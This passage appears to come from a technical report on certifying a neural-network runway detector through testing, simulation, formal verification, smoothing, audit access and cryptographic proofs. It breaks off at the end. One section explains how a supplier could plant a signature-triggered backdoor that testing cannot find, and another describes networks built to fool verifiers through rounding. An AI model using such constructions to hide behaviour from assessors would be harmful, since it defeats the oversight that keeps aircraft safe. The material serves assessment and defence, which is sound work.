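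### What can invalidate the numbers

All these calculations assume that the test approaches are a random sample of the approaches the aircraft will fly. Suppose 1 real approach in 100 has glare, the detector misses half of those, and the test set contains no approaches with glare. The true miss rate is at least 0.5%, but the detector could pass 100,000 test approaches without a miss. A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to a condition the applicant never sampled. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a study in which image classifiers did much worse on new test sets, even though the researchers had assembled them by the same process as the originals.

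Reusing a test set weakens the claim, and the applicant can partly calculate by how much. Suppose a developer tries 20 finished networks on the same 2,995 approaches, and each network's failure rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer can divide it equally, allowing each network 0.25%, which raises the number of approaches needed to about 5,990. Cima and colleagues likewise allow several models to be tried on one test set under careful control.

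This correction works only if the developer finalized all 20 networks before seeing any results. If they retrain after studying the misses, the new network needs a new test set, and even restarting the count from zero may require too few tests. Salako and Muhammad recount a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to count the old failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. In their example of 46 future demands, if the software fails on demand 1,000, restarting from zero would bring the total to 1,000 + 4,602 = 5,602 demands, whereas counting the failure requires 9,229.

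Wrong labels can make a network look worse than it is, but they can also hide its failures. If the person labelling the pictures overlooks a runway in glare and the network does too, the miss is recorded as a correct "no runway". If this hides one miss in three, a detector at the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 seems to miss only 1 in 1,500, and the applicant needs about 4,490 clean approaches instead of 2,995. Data from service are also hard to label. When a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, as Salako and Muhammad note in their 2026 paper. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also found that when logs don't distinguish misses from false alarms, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to use the logs cautiously.

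Conditions can also change after the test, such as when an airport replaces its runway lights or an airline opens a route to a snowy region. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure always applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it to another environment. An applicant should therefore state the period, routes and equipment that the test represents, and which changes would require a new test.

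Mistakes of this kind are common even in careful work. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and that bad intent is not the reason. An assessor should examine the assumptions more closely when the claimed rate is very small.

### Rare-event simulation

Simulation can supply far more tests than flying or driving. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020 and simulated more than 10 billion. But plain simulation wastes most of its runs on easy cases. Rare-event simulation concentrates on difficult cases, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for testing them more often.

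The main technique is importance sampling. Suppose glare occurs on 1 approach in 10,000, and the detector misses the runway on half of those approaches and never misses it otherwise. The true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, so a plain simulation of 1,000 approaches would probably contain no misses, and measuring the rate this way would take many thousands of runs. The engineer instead makes glare occur in half of the simulated approaches, which is 5,000 times too often, and counts each miss in glare as 1/5,000 of a miss. If 500 of the 1,000 approaches have glare and the detector misses the runway on 250 of these, the estimated miss rate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

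The accuracy of the estimate depends on the figures used to calculate it. If glare really occurs on 1 approach in 1,000, the true miss rate is ten times the estimate, and further runs will not correct the error. They also will not correct it if simulated glare is milder than real glare, or if the programmers left glare out. More runs bring the estimate closer to the miss rate in the simulator, which may be far from the miss rate in the air.

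When the claimed failure rate is very small, doubt about the simulator is the largest source of uncertainty. Suppose an applicant's simulations show one failure per billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a hazard that causes a failure every 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.00001 failures per hour, or one per 10 million hours, which is 100 times the simulated rate.

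The applicant can test the simulator by flying real approaches, recreating each one in simulation and comparing the detector's outputs. By the same rule used for clean tests, if all 299 pairs agree, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that the real and simulated outputs disagree on at most 1% of approaches. If every disagreement is a real miss that the simulator fails to reproduce, the real miss rate could still be ten times the detector's 0.1% limit. Lowering the bound on disagreement to 0.1% takes 2,995 real approaches, as many as testing the detector directly. Simulation therefore saves flying only if the applicant has other grounds for trusting it, such as separate measurements of how the camera responds to rain and glare.

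## Proving properties of a network

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a network in a given region, while a test covers only one. In formal verification, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must have throughout it. A program called a verifier then proves that the property holds, finds a counterexample (an input in the region whose output lacks the property), or runs out of time. The verifier needs the network's weights, although a supplier may be able to prove a result without disclosing them.

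### Bounding and branching

The two-neuron network, with h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − h2, is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the region is every input with x1 between 0.4 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.5, and the property is that y is at least −0.1. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

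| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| h1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| y | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 |

So y must lie between −0.3 and 0.7, but these bounds are too loose to prove that y is at least −0.1. The lower bound combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 0.3, but no input in the region produces both, because h2 is 0.3 only at (0.8, 0.5), where h1 is also 0.3.

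Splitting the problem into two cases gives an exact answer:

- If x1 + x2 is at most 1, neuron 2 is off. Then y = h1, which is never below 0.
- If x1 + x2 is more than 1, neuron 2 is on. Since x2 is at most 0.5, x1 must be more than 0.5, so neuron 1 is on too. Then y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1 − 2x2, which is at least 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

These cases cover every input in the region, so y is never below 0 and the property holds. If the property had been that y is at least 0.1, the input (0.8, 0.5) would have been a counterexample, because it gives y = 0.

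Verifiers automate these two steps. They compute bounds, and where the bounds are too loose they branch into cases and compute bounds for each. Tighter bounds mean less branching. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs, but linear formulas can take account of it. In this region, h1 is always at least 0.375(x1 − x2), and h2 is always at most 0.375(x1 + x2 − 0.5), so:

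y ≥ 0.375(x1 − x2) − 0.375(x1 + x2 − 0.5) = 0.1875 − 0.75x2 ≥ −0.1875

This is better than −0.3, but a verifier would still have to branch to prove the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best current tools combine linear bounds with branching and run on graphics processors.

Verification takes a lot of computation because of branching. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that, apart from the activation functions, a network consists of linear formulas that standard algorithms handle easily. Each neuron that could be either on or off in the region can double the number of cases, so the number can grow exponentially. In practice it is usually far smaller, because some neurons cannot switch within the region and a good bound can settle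 many cases at once. Both are more likely in a small region, which is one reason most published proofs concern small regions.

A verifier can also branch by cutting the region into smaller boxes. Five boxes are enough for interval arithmetic to prove that y is at least −0.1. This works well for networks with few inputs, since halving the range of each of 5 inputs gives only 32 boxes. Halving the range of each of the 150,528 values in a photograph would give 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes.

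Unlike code coverage, a proof depends on the weights. If x1 is between 0.8 and 1 and x2 is between 0.6 and 0.8, then h1 is at most 0.4 and h2 is at least 0.4, so y cannot be positive and the lamp stays dark. With the wrong output weights (1, 1), an error that neither code coverage nor neuron coverage revealed, the proof fails. The input (0.9, 0.7) is a counterexample because it gives y = 0.8.

### From one collision-avoidance system to 3,373 problems

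The best-known early proofs concern a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each, and each network takes five numbers describing the situation of the aircraft and scores five possible advisories. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of these networks with a tool that delays splitting a neuron into cases for as long as possible. The tool could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but some of the original proofs took days and some runs never finished.

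In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. A problem counts as solved when the verifier determines whether the property holds. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47, so an applicant who reports that a verifier solved 100% of the problems has not yet said whether the network is safe.

The overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. Its results on some of the problem sets were:

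| Networks | Size | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 weights | about 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million weights | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | images of 52 × 52 pixels | 5 minutes on average | 66 | 0 | 6 |
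| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 weights | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image networks trained to be provable | six networks | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, yet the winner solved every VGG16 problem and only 61.5% of the transformer problems. Some VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which makes the region very small. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than the on/off neurons described here, and the transformer set excludes problems that a simple method could already prove.

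The last row looks worse than ordinary use of such networks would, because its proposer chose hard problems. Before choosing them, he ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and only 5% remained unsolved. But networks that are easy to verify can be less accurate, so an applicant who needs proofs may have to accept more mistakes on ordinary images. One design classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly when trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, but only 57% when trained to withstand changes of 8/255.

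### Proofs in aviation

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarizes the agency's joint study with the aerospace company Collins, which ended in April 2023. The study applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, to help plan maintenance on the ground. The 62 problems about wear in the table come from Collins and concern the same kind of estimator. Some require the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the several hundred inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to behave sensibly when readings shift steadily in one direction, or to stay within an expected range for given inputs.

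*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) explains how the Collins team made this feasible. The requirements apply to all inputs, but the team replaced each with a set of local properties around points in the test data. They used a verifier to try to prove these properties and a simulation to search for counterexamples. They left it to later work to determine how closely the local properties approximate the original requirement. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the same tests without proofs, but it does not cover inputs far from every test point. EASA also concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs.

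Proofs can also reveal unintended behaviour. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins engineers used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Random testing might have found this too, but tests alone could not have confirmed the good behaviour for every position.

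Cofer suggests starting with networks whose inputs are a few well-defined sensor readings, where he thinks formal methods or very dense testing could support even level A. For such networks, a proof can cover the inputs between tested points. In the two-neuron network, changing each input by at most 0.05 changes y by at most 0.1. If an engineer tests all 121 points of a grid with a spacing of 0.1, every input between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of a tested point in each direction, so the engineer knows its output to within 0.1. With five inputs, the grid has 161,051 points, which is still practical, but a camera image has far too many inputs for any grid.

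Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents Collins's work on a similar aim, which is to bound the generalisation error with a mathematical guarantee instead of a statistical one. Such a bound would avoid the statistical assumptions that limit test results, such as the assumption that test approaches are independent.

### One picture at a time

For image networks, the usual region contains every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of a given picture by no more than a small amount, and the property is that the network gives the same answer for all of them. For the transformers in the competition, the permitted difference was 1/255, a single step of brightness. With 3,072 values per picture, one such region can contain more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures. But they all look the same to a person, and the region doesn't include pictures of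 the same scene at dusk or in the rain.

Other regions described in more physical terms can be just as small. One set of problems in the competition asks whether a network still recognizes an object when an indoor camera moves, and Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of how far it moves. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, calls formal methods a promising way to show robustness but says that they seem limited to local evaluations in current research.

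A local proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the runway detector misses a runway in glare, a verifier may be able to prove that the detector still misses it under every small change to the picture. The applicant still needs labelled test data, and local proofs can add to what the tests show. If a verifier proves that the answer is stable for all 2,995 pictures in an independent random sample, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that the answer is unstable for at most 1 in 1,000 pictures from the same source.

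To prove that the detector finds every runway in its ODD, an engineer would first have to define which pictures contain a runway, and nobody knows how to do that in terms of pixel values. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are a few physical quantities. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is closer than this distance" as a simple inequality. Cofer said vision networks are the hardest to verify because of both their size and the difficulty of defining their requirements. Verifiers have since become faster and can handle larger networks, but engineers still have to define the requirements.

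Researchers have found a partial way round this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They joined it to a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so an engineer can state the property in terms of position and heading. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems of this kind in the 2026 competition, proving 59 properties and refuting one. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so the applicant has to justify that network in much the same way as a simulator. For example, if it never generates glare on a wet taxiway, the proofs do not cover glare.

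Checking a converted model against the trained one also needs no definition of a runway. The property is that the two outputs differ by no more than a stated tolerance, and a proof of it is the kind of evidence EASA expects for conversion. The competition's new file format allows a property to refer to several networks. In the earlier example, a developer removed neuron 2 from the small network, which changes the output by exactly h2. In the region used above, h2 can reach 0.3, so a verifier would reject a tolerance of 0.01. If x1 is at most 0.5 instead of 0.8, h2 is always 0, and the verifier would prove that the two networks agree exactly. Such a proof lets the applicant apply evidence about the trained model to the converted one, though it does not make the trained model any better.

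### Randomised smoothing

A verifier analyzes the weights, but one kind of robustness guarantee requires only running the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to build a "smoothed" classifier from any existing one. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot greatly change the share of copies that get each answer.

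For a network with two possible answers, the smoothed answer cannot change within this distance of the picture:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

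Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network outputs "runway" for all of 2,995 noisy copies of a picture. By the same rule as for clean test approaches, p is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, R is at least 0.5 × 3.09 = 1.55. In a picture with 150,528 values, an R of 1.55 allows every value to change by about one of 255 brightness steps, or two values to change from black to white.

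Doubling R with the same noise would take about nine billion copies instead of 2,995. Stronger noise increases R with fewer copies, but the original network then has to recognize runways in very noisy pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% for R = 0.5. This means that for about half of the photographs, the smoothed classifier's answer was correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change of that size.

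The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the aircraft has to run that version. If the original network takes 10 milliseconds per picture and the smoothed version has to process 1,000 copies one after another, each answer takes 10 seconds, which is far too slow during an approach. Like most proofs about images, the guarantee is also local. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the standard noise certifies only ball-shaped regions, which poorly describe how rain or glare changes a picture. Smoothing is most useful where the main concern is small, deliberate changes to the input and there is time to run the network repeatedly.

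### Proofs about real numbers, processors that round

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the processor that runs the network rounds after each step. Suppose a processor keeps four significant digits and calculates 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 1000. The exact answer is 0.8. Working from left to right, the processor rounds 1000.4 to 1000 twice and gets 0. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4, it rounds 1000.8 to 1001 and gets 1. A proof that the result is below 0.9 would be correct for real numbers but wrong for a processor that adds in the second order.

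Actual processors keep more digits, so rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can still make a verifier's guarantee false. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents efficient ways to construct such cases for two verifiers.

Even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding can have this problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that bounds that are correct for a network's exact output may not be correct for the output that the deployed hardware computes. They built networks that detect features of their hardware and software, such as the order and precision of additions, and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. The researchers also argue that proofs about deployed networks require much more computation.

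Nobody would build such a network by accident, so the practical remedy for an honest applicant is to prove the property with a margin. In the runway lamp example, where the threshold is 0.5 and the conversion tolerance is 0.01, the applicant should prove that the trained model's score is at least 0.51 throughout the region. The work by Szász and colleagues shows why the applicant has to justify the 0.01 for the actual processor. That justification matters most when the network comes from a supplier the assessor has no particular reason to trust.

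### Checking the verifier's answer

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools received penalties for incorrect results, which include missing or invalid counterexamples. The winner received one. Some tools also use "verified" loosely. SobolBox can report that a property holds when it has only sampled the region and found no violation, and its developer says that such results are not proofs. An assessor should therefore ask which method produced each result.

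Counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the input and look at the output. Very close cases can still depend on rounding, so the organizers fixed the software version and hardware for this check. There is no equally simple check for a claim that no counterexample exists. The competition generally accepts such a claim unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have been right, but nobody found a counterexample for any of these problems, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other problem sets.

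Reading the verifier's source code is not a realistic alternative. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes direct verification of a mature verifier as close to infeasible. Vibecheck, which placed second in the competition, had no incorrect results, but its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool. An assessor would have no obvious reason to trust such a program in advance.

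The better solution is for the verifier to produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. In the case where neuron 2 is on, for example, suppose there were an input with y below −0.1. It would have to satisfy these three conditions:

h1 − (x1 − x2) ≥ 0

0.5 − x2 ≥ 0

−0.1 − h1 + (x1 + x2 − 1) > 0

If we multiply the second condition by 2 and add all three, every variable cancels, leaving the impossible −0.1 > 0. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers 1, 2 and 1. Finding multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that a checker can check them with exact fractions, without rounding in its own arithmetic, in time proportional to the size of the problem. The checker must also confirm that the cases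 together cover the whole region.

If a certificate fails its check, the verifier's answer may be wrong, or the answer may be right and only the certificate faulty. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) suggests passing the failed case to a slower solver that uses more reliable arithmetic.

The checker then has to be trustworthy. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues note that Marabou's original checker itself used rounded arithmetic. They argue that a checker should meet a higher standard than the verifier and ideally be proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a new version of Marabou's checker with such guarantees.

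Certificates are not yet standard. The competition's organizers call requiring them a longer-term goal, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that tools with probabilistic guarantees still lack them. If a verifier cannot produce a certificate, the applicant can at least run a second verifier that shares no code or method with the first. Even a valid certificate confirms only the property the engineer wrote down, for the region and arithmetic the proof assumed.

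## What to ask for when the weights are withheld

Verifiers and the strongest attacks both need a network's weights. If the aircraft manufacturer buys its runway network in a sealed unit and the supplier refuses to disclose the weights, the assessor can use neither. The assessor can still ask for other kinds of access, and for evidence that partly replaces the weights.

### Four grades of access

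An assessor who can see only outputs feeds pictures to the unit and checks whether the lamp lights. That is enough to measure a miss rate, since the calculation that led to 2,995 clean approaches uses only right and wrong answers. Unwanted behaviour is harder to find this way, because the assessor can try canals and lit motorways but learns nothing about a trigger they didn't think to test.

If the unit also reports its confidence score, the assessor can search for failures instead of guessing. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.6, 0.2) gives a score of 0.4. Raising x1 by 0.01 gives 0.41, and raising x2 by 0.01 gives 0.39, so the assessor can tell from three runs that lowering x1 and raising x2 will move the score towards zero, where the lamp goes out. An assessor who sees only the lamp would see it lit all three times. The same search is slow on a photograph with 150,528 values, because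 running the original and then changing each value once takes 150,529 runs, or about 25 minutes at 10 milliseconds a run. A program that has the weights can calculate how sensitive the score is to every value in about the time of a few runs. Casper and colleagues therefore describe many attacks from outside as indirect or inefficient versions of attacks that use the weights.

Weights and activations also let the assessor study components separately. A sealed unit might contain a filter that turns off the lamp above a certain height, and nobody can tell from outside whether a correct "no runway" came from the network or the filter.

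Training data, records and conversations with the supplier's staff show where to look for failures, though they do not show that the network works. For example, records of the supplier's own tests show which failures it has already found and tried to fix.

| Access | Does it meet its requirements? | Does it do anything nobody asked for? | Will this hold on unseen inputs? | Is the deployed model the tested one? |
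|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Yes, as a failure rate | Tests can find examples | Yes, for inputs from the same source as the tests | Yes, if the tests use the product itself |
| Outputs with scores | Same, and shows close calls | A guided search finds more examples | Same | Small differences become visible |
| Weights and activations | Also by proof, if someone can state the requirement mathematically | Attacks find still more, and proofs exclude some behaviour in small regions | Also by proof, in small regions | Yes, by comparing files |
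| Data, records and staff | Not alone | Gaps in the data suggest where to look | Shows whether the test data were independent | Shows which conversions took place |

### The argument that outputs are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot try every possible input and so has to guess which ones matter. Such guesses have proved unreliable for finding adversarial inputs, backdoors and other failures that ordinary test sets miss. They add that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries to a black box can show that failures exist but cannot provide any guarantees.

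The next premise is that deeper access makes up part of this shortfall. An auditor with the weights can run stronger attacks, look for concepts the network represents internally, or retrain it briefly to see whether harmful abilities the developer suppressed come back. Data and documents help the auditor trace a fault to its cause. Casper and colleagues also argue that developers can give this access with little more risk of leaks than they already accept. They conclude that auditors should state what access they had, and that a more thorough audit needs more access.

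Most of this is convincing, but the premise about finite queries holds only with its qualification. An assessor who draws test approaches at random from the ODD makes a further assumption, which lets them claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 without seeing the weights. The argument is therefore much stronger for rare failures and unwanted behaviour than for an average miss rate.

Suppliers usually reply that the weights are a trade secret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that audits from outside avoid some of the risks of deeper access, work for any design, and show how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their own programs on the supplier's computers but cannot copy the weights. This access needs careful design, because intermediate values can reveal the weights. In the two-neuron network,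 suppose the interface reports the sum inside neuron 1 before the activation function. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give sums of 0, 1 and −1, which reveal that the bias is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling a developer's objections to particular requests.

Security is a more serious objection where a stolen model could help someone cause harm. Inspecting the model on the developer's premises reduces this risk, and Casper and colleagues observe that employees may leak more than auditors do, since competitors regularly recruit employees. But visits cost money. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors for on-site work at nuclear facilities, and no comparable body exists for neural networks. Tests from outside and a look at the data may be all that the risk justifies for a warning lamp, but the cost of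 a visit is a poor reason to go without the evidence for automatic landing.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Everything so far assumes that the supplier is honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved how little testing can do against a dishonest one. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. Their example is a bank that buys a program to assess loan applications. The supplier could then sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing the last few digits of the amount requested.

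The construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a matching public key. In the runway unit, it could work like this:

1. The supplier adds a signature checker that runs alongside the network. It treats most of the picture as the message and the last binary digits of a few hundred pixel values as the signature.
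2. In an ordinary picture these digits are not a valid signature, so the network's answer passes through unchanged.
3. To trigger the backdoor, someone with the secret key signs the picture and writes the signature into those digits. The picture looks the same to a person, but the checker accepts the signature and reverses the answer.

This works with any network if one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography already assumes that they do. To find a picture that triggers the backdoor, a tester without the key has to forge a signature. If that takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a common design target, a computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of succeeding. Seeing triggered pictures does not help anyone work out how to alter another one.

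A measured miss rate remains valid despite the backdoor. Pictures that trigger the backdoor practically never occur by chance, so 2,995 clean approaches support the same claim as before about pictures that nobody has manipulated. But those tests give the assessor no assurance about sabotage.

Access to the weights helps against this construction, at least in principle. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the network, although they think a supplier could sometimes disguise it. They designed two other backdoors to survive full inspection of the weights and training data. One is for networks that use random Fourier features, and the other is for networks with a single hidden layer of random on/off neurons like those used here. In the Fourier version, an honest supplier draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output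 layer. A dishonest supplier draws those weights from a slightly different distribution, and no efficient program can tell the two distributions apart unless it can also solve lattice problems on which modern cryptography relies. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the network's answer. The on/off version relies on the difficulty of a different statistical problem.

These proofs do not cover deep networks in which developers train every layer, as they do for most image networks. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, but they also write that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible". That claim is stronger than their theorems support for white-box inspection.

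Retraining the network a little may not remove a backdoor, because a supplier can build any network so that such retraining leaves the network unchanged. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, disables backdoors that need only small changes to the input, but a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. *Oblivious defense in ML models*, a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others that *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites, explores how to remove backdoors without detecting them. A proof that the network's answer stays the same throughout a region of inputs excludes a backdoor within that region. But a verifier that could quickly complete such proofs for honest networks of the two special kinds could also detect backdoors, and the theorems rule out such a detector.

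The simplest precaution for the runway detector may be to protect pictures between the camera and the network. An attacker has to control exact pixel values to trigger a backdoor, and a lens and a noisy sensor rarely preserve the last digits of those values. A backdoor with error correction could tolerate some noise, but the assessor should still ask who can alter pictures after they leave the camera and how the aircraft prevents it.

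### Substitutes for handing over the weights

The assessor should first ask the supplier, whatever it offers, to commit to one set of weights by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weight file. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the file changes. Nobody can feasibly recover the weights of a real network from the fingerprint or make a different file that matches it. The same fingerprint can then identify the weights behind every later piece of evidence and those in the unit installed in the aircraft.

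| Substitute | What it can establish | Whom or what the assessor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the supplier's premises | Whatever white-box access can, for the model on display | The supplier's computers, and its word that it ships the same model |
| Independent laboratory under confidentiality | The same | The laboratory's skill and independence |
| Supplier's own proof, with a certificate | One stated property in a stated region | The checking program, and whoever runs it on the weights |
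| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated calculation used the committed weights | The cryptography, and the program that checks the proof |

An assessor working on the supplier's premises should bring their own test programs and compute the model's fingerprint themselves, because otherwise the supplier could show a clean model and ship another. A laboratory avoids repeated visits and can build up expertise, but the supplier may be paying it. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing as an example to follow, with its confidentiality clauses, common standards and legal limits on conflicts of interest.

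A simple program can check a proof certificate, but it needs the network's weights to do so, because it has to compare the certificate with the network. In the earlier example, the multipliers 1, 2 and 1 can be checked only with the inequalities they apply to, and those inequalities contain the weights. If the supplier wants to keep the weights secret, either someone the assessor trusts has to run the checker where the weights are, or the supplier has to prove in zero knowledge that the check succeeds.

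A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The supplier commits to its weights, runs the network on the assessor's picture, and returns the output with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The assessor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Developers have mostly measured the speed and size of cryptographic proofs on language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proofs for three sizes of GPT-2 run on a text of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). Proving took an average of 104, 222 and 526 seconds for models with about 124, 355 and 774 million weights. These proofs ran on ordinary processors, while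 zkLLM uses a graphics processor, so comparing the two systems' times does not show how proving time grows with model size. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which lets many computers share the work. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for networks up to 768 values wide.

At 104 seconds a picture, proving one picture from each of 2,995 approaches would take about three and a half days. Proving all 300 frames of each would take about three years on one machine. Proofs for the runway network would probably be quicker because it has only five million weights, but nobody could produce them during a landing, so they are suited to a test campaign on the ground.

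Faster methods provide less secrecy or less assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents its own protocol, which cuts checking time to 12 milliseconds by replacing some cryptographic assumptions with statistical ones. Its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes and include some of the weights, so it suits a customer who doubts the answers better than a supplier who wants to keep the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial language models, keeps the weights hidden but proves only a sample of the large multiplications.

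All these methods establish where an answer came from, not whether it is right, so a network with a backdoor passes as easily as one without. The assessor still needs labelled test pictures and must check that the proof concerns the version that flies. Proof systems typically use rounded whole-number arithmetic, and a proof about a specially rounded copy of the network does not show whether the conversion changed the network's behaviour.

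A proof of training would go further, because it could show that the weights came from a stated program and stated data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the proving time for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights by adding up timings of individual operations, without proving a complete training run. Even a complete proof would not exclude the Fourier backdoor if the supplier chose the random numbers, since that backdoor requires tampering only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the randomness. An assessor who is involved before training begins should ask for this, since it adds almost no work.

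### A bought-in network under EASA's objectives

Suppose the supplier originally trained the runway network for drones that land on asphalt by day. The network also reports other aircraft, which the manufacturer does not need. EASA's 2024 concept paper has three objectives for reusing a model that someone else has trained:

- RU-01 calls for an impact assessment before the applicant builds the model in. It covers whether the intended behaviour, ODD and performance fit the new use, whether the documentation is adequate, and whether the licence allows it.
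- RU-02 calls for a functional analysis to confirm that a commercial off-the-shelf model suits the requirements and the architecture.
- RU-03 calls for an analysis of the functions that the new product will not use, and preparations to deactivate them.

For the runway detector, a defensible division between the supplier's documents and the applicant's own work would be:

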